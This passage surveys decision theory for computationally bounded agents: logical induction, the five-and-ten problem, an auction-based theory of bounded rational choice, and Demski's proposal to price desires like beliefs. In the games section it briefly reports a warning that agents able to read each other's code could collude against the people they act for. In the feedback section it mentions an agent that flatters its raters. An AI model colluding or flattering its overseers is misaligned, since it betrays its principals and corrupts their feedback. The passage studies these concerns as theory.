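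Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. For example, someone who sometimes has a secret may benefit from refusing certain questions even when they have nothing to hide, so that a refusal reveals nothing. Before learning b, the agent would also prefer to replace its decision rule with a different one, which Garrabrant calls a bad sign for any decision theory.

Updateless decision theory solves the problem for ordinary evidence. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility by the credences it had before any observations. A logical inductor has no such starting credences, only the prices of earlier days. The prices of a very early day are too crude to evaluate a policy, and those of a late day may already reflect the fact that the agent should ignore. Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* lists a failed attempt to solve this with "universal inductors".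 It also lists as an open problem whether any easily computable set of starting credences about logical facts performs well once the agent updates it on the results of computations.

### Whether the method for beliefs extends to choice

Earlier in 2017, Demski had proposed on a forum to do for expected utility theory what logical induction had done for probability. He was dissatisfied with the usual foundations. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility, but their theorem takes the probabilities as given. The Dutch book argument supports the probability axioms but assumes that the agent values bets by their expected utility, so each argument relies on what the other is supposed to prove.

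Demski wanted to justify both together, using only arguments in which an agent that breaks the rule ends up worse off. He sketched one for Jeffrey's rule that the desirability of "A or B" is an average of the desirabilities of A and B. Suppose someone values a picnic in Alder Park at 10, one in Buckeye Park at 4, and a picnic in one or the other at 12. Once she learns which park it will be, she will pay to go back to not knowing, and a trader can charge her again and again. Demski called the argument incomplete. If it could be made to work, the next step would be to weaken it for agents with limited computing power, as the 2016 criterion had weakened the Dutch book argument. He returned to the foundations in *Complete Class*.

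One commenter was not optimistic and gave two reasons. The first was that nobody had arrived at logical induction through Dutch books. People saw the resemblance only afterwards, and the commenter said that justifications found afterwards do not create theories. The commenter put little weight on this point, and Demski answered that an idea can be fruitful even if it played no part in the discovery.

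The second reason was that a decision theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about is more than expected utility theory under limited resources. Logical uncertainty, by contrast, is probability theory under limited resources, so a weaker Dutch book argument helped there. The commenter thought that the project, if it succeeded, would yield preferences over worlds that contain the agent, and that expected utility theory combined with logical inductors might nearly provide these already. Demski replied that he did not consider expected utility theory well understood. The most he concretely hoped for was a decision theory for logically uncertain agents that is consistent over time and does not require an arbitrary choice of how long to run the inductor.

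Garrabrant's two obstacles support the commenter's point about choice. An agent whose inductor fully meets the criterion can still take $5 for ever, so the better beliefs that the criterion guarantees are not enough for good choices. But the objection doesn't count against a weaker standard of coherence for desires. If anything, the commenter assumes that such a standard is within reach and doubts that it would solve the harder problem.

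### Hypotheses that make promises

Oesterheld approached the problem through economics. According to *How to do conceptual research* (2024), an interview with him, he wanted to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which rates each action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Because logical induction resembles a prediction market, he turned to the literature on such markets and found essentially the same difficulty that Garrabrant had described. An existing remedy relied on randomisation, which did not suit his purpose. He and Conitzer designed an auction that works without randomisation, and they then developed the theory of bounded inductive rationality with Demski.

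In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent faces a series of decisions. In each one, it chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. This avoids a contradiction that arises when rewards depend on the agent's own program. Suppose one option gives 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the better option would know which one it was about to choose, and would therefore know that the other was better.

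In each round, the agent chooses an option and gives an estimate of the reward it will get. Each hypothesis also has a recommended option and a promised reward for that round. The agent has a list of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within a certain time. In this theory, the agent is rational if it meets two conditions.

1. **It does not overestimate.** The average of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds has a limit of at most 0 as T grows, or at least stays below any positive margin from some round on.
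2. **It covers every hypothesis.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The evidence comes from test rounds, in which the agent takes the recommended option. The sum of (reward − promise) over the test rounds so far must fall towards minus infinity, as measured at the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent.

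The five-and-ten problem shows how these conditions work together. One hypothesis always recommends $10 and promises a reward of 1. The promise holds whenever the agent tests it, so the hypothesis's record is always exactly 0. The agent can therefore estimate less than 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since the agent also must not overestimate, its average reward must approach 1. It can achieve that only by taking $10 in nearly every round, and it doesn't have to keep trying $5 forever.

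The trader in Garrabrant's example could keep the agent from choosing 10 by betting that 10 was bad. A hypothesis cannot do this, because it can only make promises about the option it recommends.

Promises also guard against unfair tests of policies. Suppose an agent chooses between 0.3 and 0.5 in even rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in odd rounds, and follows whichever policy has earned the higher average reward. One policy always takes the larger number, and a worse one takes 0.5 in even rounds but only 0.6 in odd rounds. If the agent tests the first policy only in even rounds and the second only in odd rounds, their averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. With promises, a hypothesis that recommends the larger number can promise 0.9 in odd rounds. An agent that estimates it will get only 0.6 in those rounds has to test the promise in one of them, and finds that the promise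 holds.

### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at 0. In round n, the i-th hypothesis on the list receives an allowance, for example 1 ÷ (n × i²). Each round works as follows.

1. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all the money in its account if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and announces the winning bid as its estimate.
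3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

No account can go below zero, because no hypothesis bids more than it has. The winning bids combined can therefore exceed the combined rewards by at most the total of the allowances. With the allowance above, this limits the average overestimate to about 0.012 over the first thousand rounds and 0.00002 over the first million, so the first condition holds.

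Now suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often. If it won only finitely many auctions, its allowances would eventually bring its account above 1. From then on it could always bid its full promise and would win whenever that promise exceeded the other bids, which contradicts the assumption that it won only finitely many. So the agent tests it infinitely often. Whenever it promises more than the winning bid, its account must hold less than it promised, and so less than 1. Its total allowance grows without limit, so its total losses in the tests must too, which is the second condition.

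In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends 5 and promises 0.5, the third recommends 10 and promises 1, and no others interfere. If ties go to the hypothesis higher on the list, the third needs more than 0.5 in its account to win, and it first wins in round 52. It pays about 0.50 and receives 1, so it can bid its full promise from then on, and the agent never takes 5 again.

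If the same hypothesis is in twentieth place, its first win comes only after more than 10^86 rounds. Nostalgebraist's complaint about limit results also applies here, though the designer can partly control the delay. An allowance of 1 ÷ (√n × i²) also satisfies the proof and reduces the wait to about 10,000 rounds, but it raises the bound on the average overestimate over the first thousand rounds from 0.012 to about 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their theory applies only in the long run. They argue that no theory could determine how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

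The agent needs little more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If each hypothesis takes time of order g(t) in round t, the agent takes time of order g(t) × q(t), where q can grow almost as slowly as one likes. The agent has to be somewhat slower than its hypotheses. Otherwise, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then never test that hypothesis, which would violate the second condition.

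The auction only compares bids, whereas MarketMaker has to search for prices. The auction doesn't require a credence in any sentence, not even "the agent takes 10", or an estimate for the options that aren't chosen. A hypothesis can compute its promise by arithmetic or any other method, but the agent judges the hypothesis only by the rewards that follow.

### Guaranteed rewards, lotteries and regret

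An agent that meets the two conditions may be able, in each round, to efficiently identify an option and compute a reward that the option is sure to bring. If so, its average reward will in the limit be at least the average of those guaranteed rewards. A trader therefore can't keep taking money from such an agent if it can refuse to trade, although the agent may lose some at first. In the problem where one option pays 0.5 and the other pays only an agent that does not take it, the agent learns to take the 0.5. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, it learns to make the choice that the predictor rewards.

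The theory also covers remote digits of π. Suppose that in round t the agent can take a sure amount x or a ticket that pays 1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. For each small margin ε, another recommends the ticket and promises 0.5 − ε. If nobody can predict these digits with the computing power available, the tickets pay 0.5 on average in the test rounds, which is more than the second kind of hypothesis promises. In the limit, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of x and 0.5. If x alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent must earn 0.55 on average, which requires taking the ticket when x is 0.4 and the sure amount when x is 0.6.

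Oesterheld and colleagues prove this in general, both for truly random payoffs and for payoffs that only look random to an agent with limited computing power. A sequence looks random in this sense if no efficient rule for picking rounds in advance can find a set of rounds with a different average. Agents therefore learn to value such lotteries at their expected reward. The theory thus supports the agent's price of 99 cents for a $10 ticket on one value of a remote decimal digit, without assuming that the agent has coherent credences.

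An agent could instead maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's credences, with some random exploration. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that some such agent would meet their two conditions, but they reject the idea that rationality requires randomising. In theories that do require it, the goal is usually to minimise regret, the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward a better option would have given. Suppose an agent takes option A with probability p, option A gives a reward of 0.25 + p/2, and option B always gives p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have given 1. An agent that always takes B has no regret but gets only 0.25.

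This theory does not overcome Garrabrant's second obstacle, because the agent makes each choice only for the current round's reward. In the game with the bit b, suppose the agent followed the better policy and took 5 points whenever b was 0. One hypothesis could then promise 10 points for taking 10 when b is 0, and another could promise 110, or very slightly less, for taking 10 when b is 1. Both promises would hold, so the agent's estimates would have to average about 60 points. But it would earn only 57.5 on average, so it would be overestimating its rewards and could not keep following this policy.

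### Games between two such agents

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider two of these agents playing a repeated game against each other. In the limit, each agent earns at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. Conversely, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than these guaranteed amounts, there are two agents that meet the conditions and whose play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern.

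In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation qualifies because it gives each player more than the 0.2 that defecting guarantees. The proof constructs two agents that always estimate their reward at 0.5 and cooperate in, for example, 96% of rounds. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests a hypothesis that promises more than 0.5 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 gets only 0.2 in each test, so its record falls without limit and the agent is allowed to reject it.

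The agents cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. Agents that minimise regret would learn to defect. But the proof sets up the tests so that even a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.6, the usual reward for cooperation, gets 0, because the other agent defects in exactly the rounds when it is tested. The theorem also covers patterns arbitrarily close to constant defection. It shows that rational agents of this kind can cooperate, but not that two agents built separately would learn to. Cooperation between programs is not always welcome either. Levine warns that agents able to read each other's code could collude against the people they act for.

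*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also finds that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a single prisoner's dilemma, but handles untaken actions differently. When an agent considers an action it would never take, it infers that the world must follow different laws from the actual ones. It needs no exploration to form an expectation about the action, but that expectation depends on its prior probabilities for the possible sets of laws.

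### Rewards as a starting point

The theory of bounded inductive rationality takes rewards as given. After each choice the agent receives a number, and its only aim is to make that number large. Because numbers are ordered, preferences among rewards cannot be circular, as they were for the academic with three contracts. An agent with incoherent desires would first have to turn them into such numbers, and the theory gives no method for doing this.

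It doesn't require the agent's estimates to be coherent with one another either. An agent could underestimate in one kind of round and overestimate in another, as long as the errors balance and no hypothesis exposes them. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors approach.

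## Desires priced like beliefs: the proposal of 2020

A theory of choice that starts from rewards needs someone to supply the reward values. In 2020 Demski proposed that an agent could instead treat its estimates of how good things are the way a logical inductor treats its credences, as prices it may revise however it likes as long as no trader can easily exploit them. The proposal builds on Jeffrey's work of the 1960s, in which an agent's desires are about the same claims as its beliefs.

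### Desirability without outcomes

Most versions of expected utility theory start from outcomes, such as the good meal, the hunger and the death in the mushroom example. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, raises the strong objection that nobody can be certain what good or harm will come of anything. Savage had offered "a refreshing swim with friends" as an outcome, but the swimmer may get cramp, and may then drown. Suppose a swim without cramp is worth 0.9 to her, a cramp that she survives 0.5, and drowning 0. If 2% of cramps are fatal, a swim with cramp is worth 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. If she gets cramp on one swim in ten, a swim is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.859. That value depends on her beliefs at every step, and one could divide each case further.

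Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, therefore does not use outcomes. Every claim has a credence and a desirability, and one can always divide it into more specific claims. No claim describes a complete world, so the theory needs no utility function that assigns a number to each world. Its central rule is the weighted average from the picnic example, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* extends to any number of exclusive cases.

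The rule looks simpler if one multiplies each desirability by the credence in the claim. Let V(A) = P(A) × U(A). Then for exclusive claims

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B),

V(A or B) = V(A) + V(B),

and the desirability of any claim is V ÷ P. Broome calls V a convenient construction. In Demski's proposal it can serve as a price.

Bolker proved that one can derive such numbers from an agent's preferences alone if the preferences meet four conditions. First, the agent can rank any two claims, and the rankings never form a cycle. Second, the ranking is continuous in a technical sense. Third, if A and B exclude each other, "A or B" ranks between them. Fourth, a test of whether two claims are equally likely gives the same answer whichever third option it uses. Suppose you like Alder Park and Buckeye Park equally and dislike staying at home. If you are indifferent between "Alder or home" and "Buckeye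 or home", you must think the two parks equally likely. Replacing "home" with any other option you like more or less than the parks must give the same answer. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that one can explain this condition only by assuming the arithmetic it is meant to support, though he thinks Savage's theory has the same fault.

Desirability in this sense measures how welcome a piece of news would be, which is not always a good guide to action. Broome's example is a prisoner's dilemma against your twin, who thinks much as you do. You each get 5 if both of you are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. If you are 90% sure that your twin will do the same as you, being nice has a desirability of 4.5 and being nasty only 1.6. Yet you get more by being nasty, whatever your twin does. Broome accepts that this may count against the theory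 as an account of decision, but not as an account of value, since learning that you were going to be nice would be good news.

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory does not yet help a bounded agent, because it treats logically equivalent sentences as the same claim and so requires logical omniscience.

### Different beliefs behind the same preferences

Preferences that meet Bolker's conditions do not determine the credences and desirabilities behind them. Suppose two people each expect a picnic in Alder Park, a picnic in Buckeye Park, or no picnic, with the following credences and desirabilities:

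| Claim | First person's credence | First person's desirability | Second person's credence | Second person's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Buckeye | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| No picnic | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Alder or Buckeye | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.86 |
| Alder or no picnic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Buckeye or no picnic | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.625 | 0.6 |

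Both people rank the six claims in the same order, including the tie between "Buckeye" and "Alder or no picnic". But the first thinks Alder and no picnic are equally likely, while the second thinks Alder is three times as likely as no picnic.

Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes all the alternatives. If P and V fit an agent's preferences, then so do

P′ = cV + dP and V′ = aV + bP

for any numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc is positive, the new credences are all positive, and the certain claim keeps a credence of 1. Nothing else fits. The second person's numbers come from the first person's with a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0.5.

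Other theories distinguish the two people by their preferences about gambles. If a fair coin were to decide between Alder and no picnic, the gamble would be worth 0.5 to each of them. The first person would be indifferent between the gamble and Buckeye, while the second would prefer Buckeye. But such gambles may be causally impossible, since no coin can decide tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it doesn't need them. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* instead starts from two rankings, one of how likely the agent thinks claims are and one of how much the agent wants them to be true. It shows that together these rankings can determine the credences completely and the desirabilities up to a choice of zero and unit.

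Preferences alone determine the credences uniquely in only one case, when desirabilities are unbounded both above and below. Then c must be 0, since any other value would make some new credence negative. The 2016 paper proves theorems about the values that a logical inductor expects quantities to have, but only for quantities between 0 and 1, so a market built on these theorems never meets this condition. The agent doesn't need it to, because its market gives credences and desirabilities separately, but an observer who sees only the agent's preferences can't determine its credences uniquely.

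### Demski's step

Jeffrey's theory requires exact coherence, which may be very hard to maintain. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski suggested relaxing this requirement, as the 2016 criterion had relaxed the probability axioms. The agent may update its expectations in any way, as long as a Dutch book against them is not too easy to find. He contrasted this with the view that utility is a computable function of the complete physical state of the world. He rejected that view partly because people care about things like beauty, not particles, and partly because some preferences are not computable.

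Demski starts with the agent's expectations, whereas the view he rejected starts with a utility function and derives the expectations from it. An agent that evaluates claims directly doesn't have to know how to evaluate a whole world. Demski found it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about particular claims.

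Utility then becomes a logically uncertain variable, the 2016 paper's term for a quantity between 0 and 1 that a formula defines but the reasoner may be unable to compute. A logical inductor prices only sentences, so on day n its expectation of a variable X is the average of its prices for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n".

The post gives the idea in a few bullet points and leaves open how to set up the market. One simple way uses two contracts for each claim A. The first is the ordinary share in A, priced at P(A). The second, "utility if A", pays the agent's utility if A is true and nothing otherwise. Its price is V(A), and the agent's desirability for A is V(A)/P(A). The money serves only to score the traders, so it doesn't matter whether the agent would enjoy having it.

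### A trade against inconsistent desires

The following numbers are an illustration, not an example of Demski's. Let A and B exclude each other, with credences 0.4 and 0.2 and desirabilities 1.0 and 0.1. By Jeffrey's rule, "A or B" should have a desirability of

(0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.7.

Suppose the agent says 0.5 instead. It then prices "utility if A or B" at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but prices "utility if A" at 0.40 and "utility if B" at 0.02, a total of 0.42. A trader buys the first contract, sells the other two and keeps the difference of 0.12. Let u be the agent's utility, whatever it turns out to be.

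| What is true | Trader receives | Trader owes | Trader's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | u | u | 0.12 |
| B | u | u | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The trader gains 0.12 in every case, and needs only the fact that A and B exclude each other, not the value of u. Until the deductive process has established this fact, there is a plausible world in which both are true. In that world the trader receives u but owes 2u, and could lose as much as 0.88. As with the overpriced pair of claims about a program's output, a trader that keeps one such position open at a time will exploit the market if mistakes of this size recur forever. The agent must therefore make mistakes of any fixed size only finitely often, for every sequence of exclusive pairs that an efficient program can write out.

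The agent ranks "A or B" between A and B, as Bolker's axiom requires, and its desirability of 0.5 for "A or B" would be correct if its credences were about 0.27 in A and 0.33 in B. An observer who saw only how the agent ranked these three claims could attribute those credences to it and find nothing wrong. The trade works because the agent has also stated its credences, which are different.

### What settles the bets

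In an ordinary prediction market, somebody eventually announces the result and pays the winners. A proof from the deductive process may settle a bet on a sentence of arithmetic. It is less clear what could settle a bet on an agent's utility.

The 2016 definition of exploitation doesn't require bets to settle, so a position that cancels out, such as the one above, counts as a gain even if nobody ever learns the value of u. Most coherence requirements on desires depend on trades of this kind.

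A bet on how high u is does not cancel out. Suppose the contract that pays u costs 0.90 every day, and a trader sells one each day on the assumption that u is 0.2. If the deductive process never produces a theorem about u, there is always a plausible world in which u is 1. In that world the trader loses 0.10 on each sale, so after a thousand days it could be down by 100. Its possible losses have no limit, so it doesn't exploit the market, and the price can stay at 0.90 forever.

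If the deductive process does prove on day 10 that u is at most 0.2, the trader gains at least 0.70 on every sale at 0.90, old or new. Before the proof, its possible losses totaled at most 0.90. The trader therefore exploits any market that keeps the price at 0.90, so a logical inductor has to lower the price.

Suppose an agent reverses the desirabilities in the earlier illustration, giving A 0.1 and B 1.0. Its desirability for "A or B" should then be (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.0) ÷ 0.6 = 0.4. If it assigns that value, no trader can profit from these three claims without information about u. Two agents can therefore want opposite things and both be coherent, much as the shopper with inconsistent purchases could become consistent by favouring either bread or cheese.

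The outcome depends on how one defines u. A designer could define it by a formula, for instance as the score that a certain program would give after a very long computation. The deductive process may then settle the bets, and the agent's uncertainty about its desires is ordinary logical uncertainty. But utility is then still a function, even if the agent may never be able to evaluate it. A designer could instead add a new symbol u to the language, with the single axiom that it lies between 0 and 1. The 2016 theorems still apply, but nothing will ever prove or refute "u > 1/2". The price of such a sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, which depends on the order of the traders and on how the algorithm chooses among acceptable prices. The agent therefore remains unsure of its own utility however long it thinks.

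Evidence or proof can correct the credences on which the price of a derived desire, such as the wish for a hammer, depends. The contract for a basic desire never pays out, so no payout can correct its price, which fits Hume's view that basic desires are neither true nor false.

### How far the 2016 theorems carry over

If utility lies between 0 and 1, much of the mathematics needs no change. Garrabrant and colleagues proved their results on expected values for every logically uncertain variable, including "u if A is true, and 0 otherwise". Each variable's expectation converges, and if the axioms prove that one variable is the sum of two others, its expectation approaches the sum of theirs, which gives Jeffrey's rule in the limit.

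The guarantees apply to V and P separately, but desirability is V divided by P, so the guarantees on desirability weaken as the credence in a claim falls. If P(A) is 0.5, an error of 0.0005 in V(A) changes the desirability of A by 0.001. If P(A) is 0.001, the same error changes it by 0.5. The agent that took $5 for ever had this problem, since its credence in taking $10 tended to 0. Jeffrey's theory has a similar gap even for ideal agents. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* points out that an agent that is certain what it will do has no defined desirabilities for the acts it has ruled out, and so cannot say which of them would have been second best. The chapter remedies this by allowing credences conditional on claims whose credence is 0, but a market that divides one price by another does not provide them.

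The restriction to values between 0 and 1 is hard to remove. Suppose u can be any positive number, and neither the axioms nor the deductive process ever sets an upper bound on it. A trader buys one share of "u > 1" on day 1, one of "u > 2" on day 2, and so on. If the total cost of these shares is finite, the trader's possible losses are limited. Its possible winnings are unlimited, because on every day n there is a plausible world in which all n shares pay, so the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor must therefore price these shares so that their total cost is infinite. In ordinary probability theory, the expected value of u is at least the sum of the probabilities that u exceeds 1, 2, 3 and so on, so an infinite sum means an infinite expected utility. An agent that assigns infinite expected utility to most of its options cannot use expected utility to choose among them.

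Jeffrey's theory can allow unbounded utilities. Broome explains that other theories exclude them because they could be combined into a gamble of infinite value, as in the St Petersburg game, where the prize doubles with each toss of a coin while the chance of winning it halves. Such a gamble requires attaching chosen probabilities to the prizes. In Jeffrey's theory, each claim keeps the credence the agent gives it, and very good claims can have credences small enough to keep the average finite. A logical inductor doesn't have this freedom, because it must allow for every ceiling that some trader might doubt.

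One can rescale bounded utilities to fit between 0 and 1, but this loses some precision. In the mushroom example, death, hunger and a good meal would be worth 0, about 0.98 and 1 on the new scale. Because the market's expectation on day n uses thresholds 1/n apart, it cannot distinguish a good meal from hunger before day 51, even if the market's prices reflect the exact utility of each. If the worst outcome had a lower utility, distinguishing them would take even longer.

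### Changing one's mind without Bayes' rule

Demski's proposal lets an agent change its expectations without having observed anything. In orthodox accounts of learning, by contrast, an agent changes its credences only by observing something, becoming certain of it and applying Bayes' rule. Jeffrey rejected this view, and *Radical Probabilism* (2020), also by Demski, explains Jeffrey's alternative and connects it with logical induction.

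Jeffrey began with uncertain observations. Somebody who sees a cloth in dim light may become 80% confident that it is red without being certain of anything that would justify exactly 80%. If q is her new credence in E, Jeffrey's rule for any other claim X is

new P(X) = q × P(X given E) + (1 − q) × P(X given not-E).

If she is 90% sure that the cloth is hers supposing it is red, and 10% sure supposing it isn't, she should now be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% sure that it is hers.

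This rule still assumes that her conditional credences, the 90% and the 10%, stay the same. Jeffrey dropped that assumption too. A Dutch book argument supports keeping them fixed, but it works only if the bookie knows in advance how the agent will revise her credences. If she can't foresee this herself, the bookie wins by knowing more than she does. Demski wants to let conditional credences change mainly because of logical uncertainty. An agent often can't predict what it will believe after thinking about a difficult proof without doing the thinking.

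The freedom has limits, and two of them apply to desires as well as beliefs. One is that an agent's prices must eventually converge. If the price of the contract that pays u falls below 0.3 and rises above 0.7 infinitely often, a trader who doesn't know u can buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining at least 0.4 each time and never risking more than 0.3. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee convergence. Suppose someone is sure that a fair coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Whenever she has seen equally many heads and tails, she is back at even odds between her two hypotheses, and the next toss moves her to 60:40 in favor of one of them. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often, so her credences never converge.

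The other limit is that an agent should not expect its price for a contract to move in a particular direction. Suppose an agent prices the contract that pays u at 0.80 today but expects a price of 0.50 next month. A trader sells the agent that contract for 0.80 and buys from it, for 0.50, a second contract that will pay next month's price of the first. Next month the second contract pays exactly enough to buy back the first, and the trader keeps 0.30. An agent that expects to care less about something after thinking it over should therefore care less about it now.

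That conclusion would be absurd if it applied to every way of changing one's mind. A person offered a pill that scrambles beliefs has no reason to adopt now what she would believe after taking it. Demski answers that an agent trusts a certain process of reasoning, not whatever it happens to believe next. In his view, its values likewise depend on its trust in the reasoning that extends and refines them, rather than on a fixed function. He acknowledges that this is an interpretation and does not follow from the axioms. Logical induction makes part of this interpretation precise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap between what a logical inductor expects a quantity to be and what it expects its own later estimate to be shrinks to zero. The theorem applies to the later prices that the program defines, not to whatever a damaged computer prints.

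Trust in one's own reasoning also does little to make different agents agree. According to *Radical Probabilism*, two rational agents will eventually agree where they get good feedback, but otherwise neither has to trust the other, no matter how long the other has thought. If nothing ever settles the bets on utility, two such agents may never agree about what is good.

### Feedback that may itself be wrong

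The obvious remedy is feedback, such as people's ratings of what the agent does. But the 2016 algorithm treats whatever the deductive process produces as proved, and never withdraws it. Suppose one person's rating enters as "u > 0.7" and another's as "u < 0.3". Once the deductive process proves that these can't both hold, no plausible world is left. From then on, no trader's position has any value, so no trader can exploit the market and the criterion permits any prices, for beliefs as well as desires.

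It is safer to enter only the fact that a person gave a certain rating. The market can then learn to predict ratings, but this doesn't settle what they indicate about u. One trader might bet that u is high whenever the ratings are high, while another bets that high ratings show only that the agent has flattered the raters. Both may predict the ratings perfectly, and because nobody observes u, neither ever loses money to the other over their disagreement. The trader that kept an agent from taking $10 survived similarly, because its bets were never tested.

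Jeffrey's later treatment of uncertain evidence suggests a way to weigh feedback. One states how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, instead of stating a new credence. In an example from *Radical Probabilism*, somebody thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that an ancient object was made on Earth and not by aliens. A metallurgist's tests favour Earth by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's study favours aliens by 2 to 1. Multiplying gives 3 × 4 × ½ = 6, so the new odds are 6 to 1 for Earth. The order of the reports makes no difference, whereas with Jeffrey's first rule it can. One could weigh a person's verdict on an act in the same way, but somebody has to judge how reliable the person is, and that judgement may be wrong too.

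Demski took up this regress in *Normativity* (2020). He argued that human values have no ground truth in the sense that matters for what one ought to do, although there are facts about what people would do and which arguments they would accept. There is only a process of revision, in which any particular thing can be revised, including what counts as a legitimate revision. *Learning Normativity* adds that no type of feedback is perfectly trustworthy. If people label examples of good and bad behaviour, for instance, some of the labels will be wrong.

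Demski suggested letting a system learn at every level at once. People could give it a rough definition of their values, such as what they would think after considering the matter for a very long time. They could then point out that people who think for too long may go mad or drift away from what they cared about, and comment on how the system reasons about this flaw. The system would generalise from all of this feedback. He thought that nobody could ever specify human values completely, but that the system's uncertainty would eventually be close enough to people's own that they could stop correcting it.

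This changes the role of coherence. In the earlier post, resistance to exploitation was the one standard that an agent's expectations had to meet. In *Normativity* Demski still credits logical induction with progress, but he asks whether a theory of rationality needs any foundation that is exempt from revision. When a commenter said that he preferred circular justification to an infinite series of levels, Demski replied that theories based on coherence alone tend to assume a fixed notion of coherence, which should itself be open to question. He had also become more cautious about human minds. He still found expectations about claims easier to believe in than a utility function, but he said that even that idea "falls apart at the seams", since nobody has every claim in mind at once and it would be hard to say which brain signals are the expectations.

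Another commenter saw a tension in the plan, because any formal system has assumptions it cannot revise, while a system that could revise everything would be under no rational constraint. Demski compared what he wanted to a programmable computer, whose fixed hardware places few limits on what it can run. He was aiming for something between that and Solomonoff induction, which can never conclude that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to judge programs. The comparison shows that a fixed system can leave a great deal open to revision, but not which revisions would be improvements. The 2020 proposal has no theorems like those of 2016 to show that.

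Demski tried to build a formal model using quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. *Recursive Quantilizers II* still requires that the system be able to learn even though any one piece of data may be corrupt, and adds that people should be able to give uncertain feedback. It corrects some faults in the first model, but in the same post Demski wrote that he was beginning to doubt whether quantilizers were the right place to start.

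## The dispute over ontology and uncomputable preferences, 2020 to 2021

Pricing desires like beliefs is worth the trouble only if ordinary utility functions are inadequate in some way. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski attacks one common conception of them, which he calls reductive utility. It has three parts:

1. A world is a complete physical description of the universe, down to every particle or whatever else physics treats as basic.
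2. A rational agent's preferences amount to a function that assigns a number to each world.
3. Given a description of a world, a program can compute this number to any desired precision.

The usual argument for the third part is that an agent must be able to evaluate its utility function in order to use it. One commenter found this weak, because people constantly aim at things they cannot evaluate. For example, a general can see that a move makes victory more likely without working out the probability of victory. Demski replied that programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, also rely on rough estimates for unfinished positions. But they learn these estimates from feedback, he said, and feedback requires that somebody can eventually compute who won. He therefore still thought the view was easy to fall into.

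Demski later admitted that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by bundling the three parts. One can think utility is a function of worlds without thinking a program can compute it, and one can describe worlds in terms other than physics. His two main arguments concern different parts of the view. Kosoy, who had proved the ceiling on each gambler's winnings, answered both in the comments on the post and in a later review.

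### People, tables and particles

An agent's ontology is the set of things it uses to describe the world. If its utility is a function of arrangements of particles, but it cares about beauty and consciousness, then the function must include a way to detect them in those arrangements. Another problem arises when the agent learns better physics. Suppose it assigned utilities to worlds made of particles with definite positions, and then learned quantum mechanics. Its utility function would be undefined for every world it now considered possible. Researchers call this an ontological crisis.

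Demski starts instead from the claims an agent can think about. The agent infers both tables and quarks from experience, and it can attach a desirability to a claim about either. Demski also doubts that agents ever have complete worlds in mind. One can always add a fact to a description of the world, and somebody who learns about quarks can add them to her picture without changing what she thinks about tables. Bolker's axioms likewise assume that one can divide every claim further. A logical inductor fits this picture fairly well, since on any day it has given only finitely many sentences a price above 0.

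Kosoy agreed that the problem was real but denied that it was an argument against utility functions. A utility function can take as input a description of the world in the agent's own concepts. Someone who cares about people has some model of what a person is, perhaps with a fuzzy boundary, and her utility depends on what happens to the things that fit the model. Physics gives her a more detailed account of how those things behave. On this view, an agent that wants paperclips and learns chemistry gets better at predicting what will happen to paperclips, but its utility still depends on how many there are.

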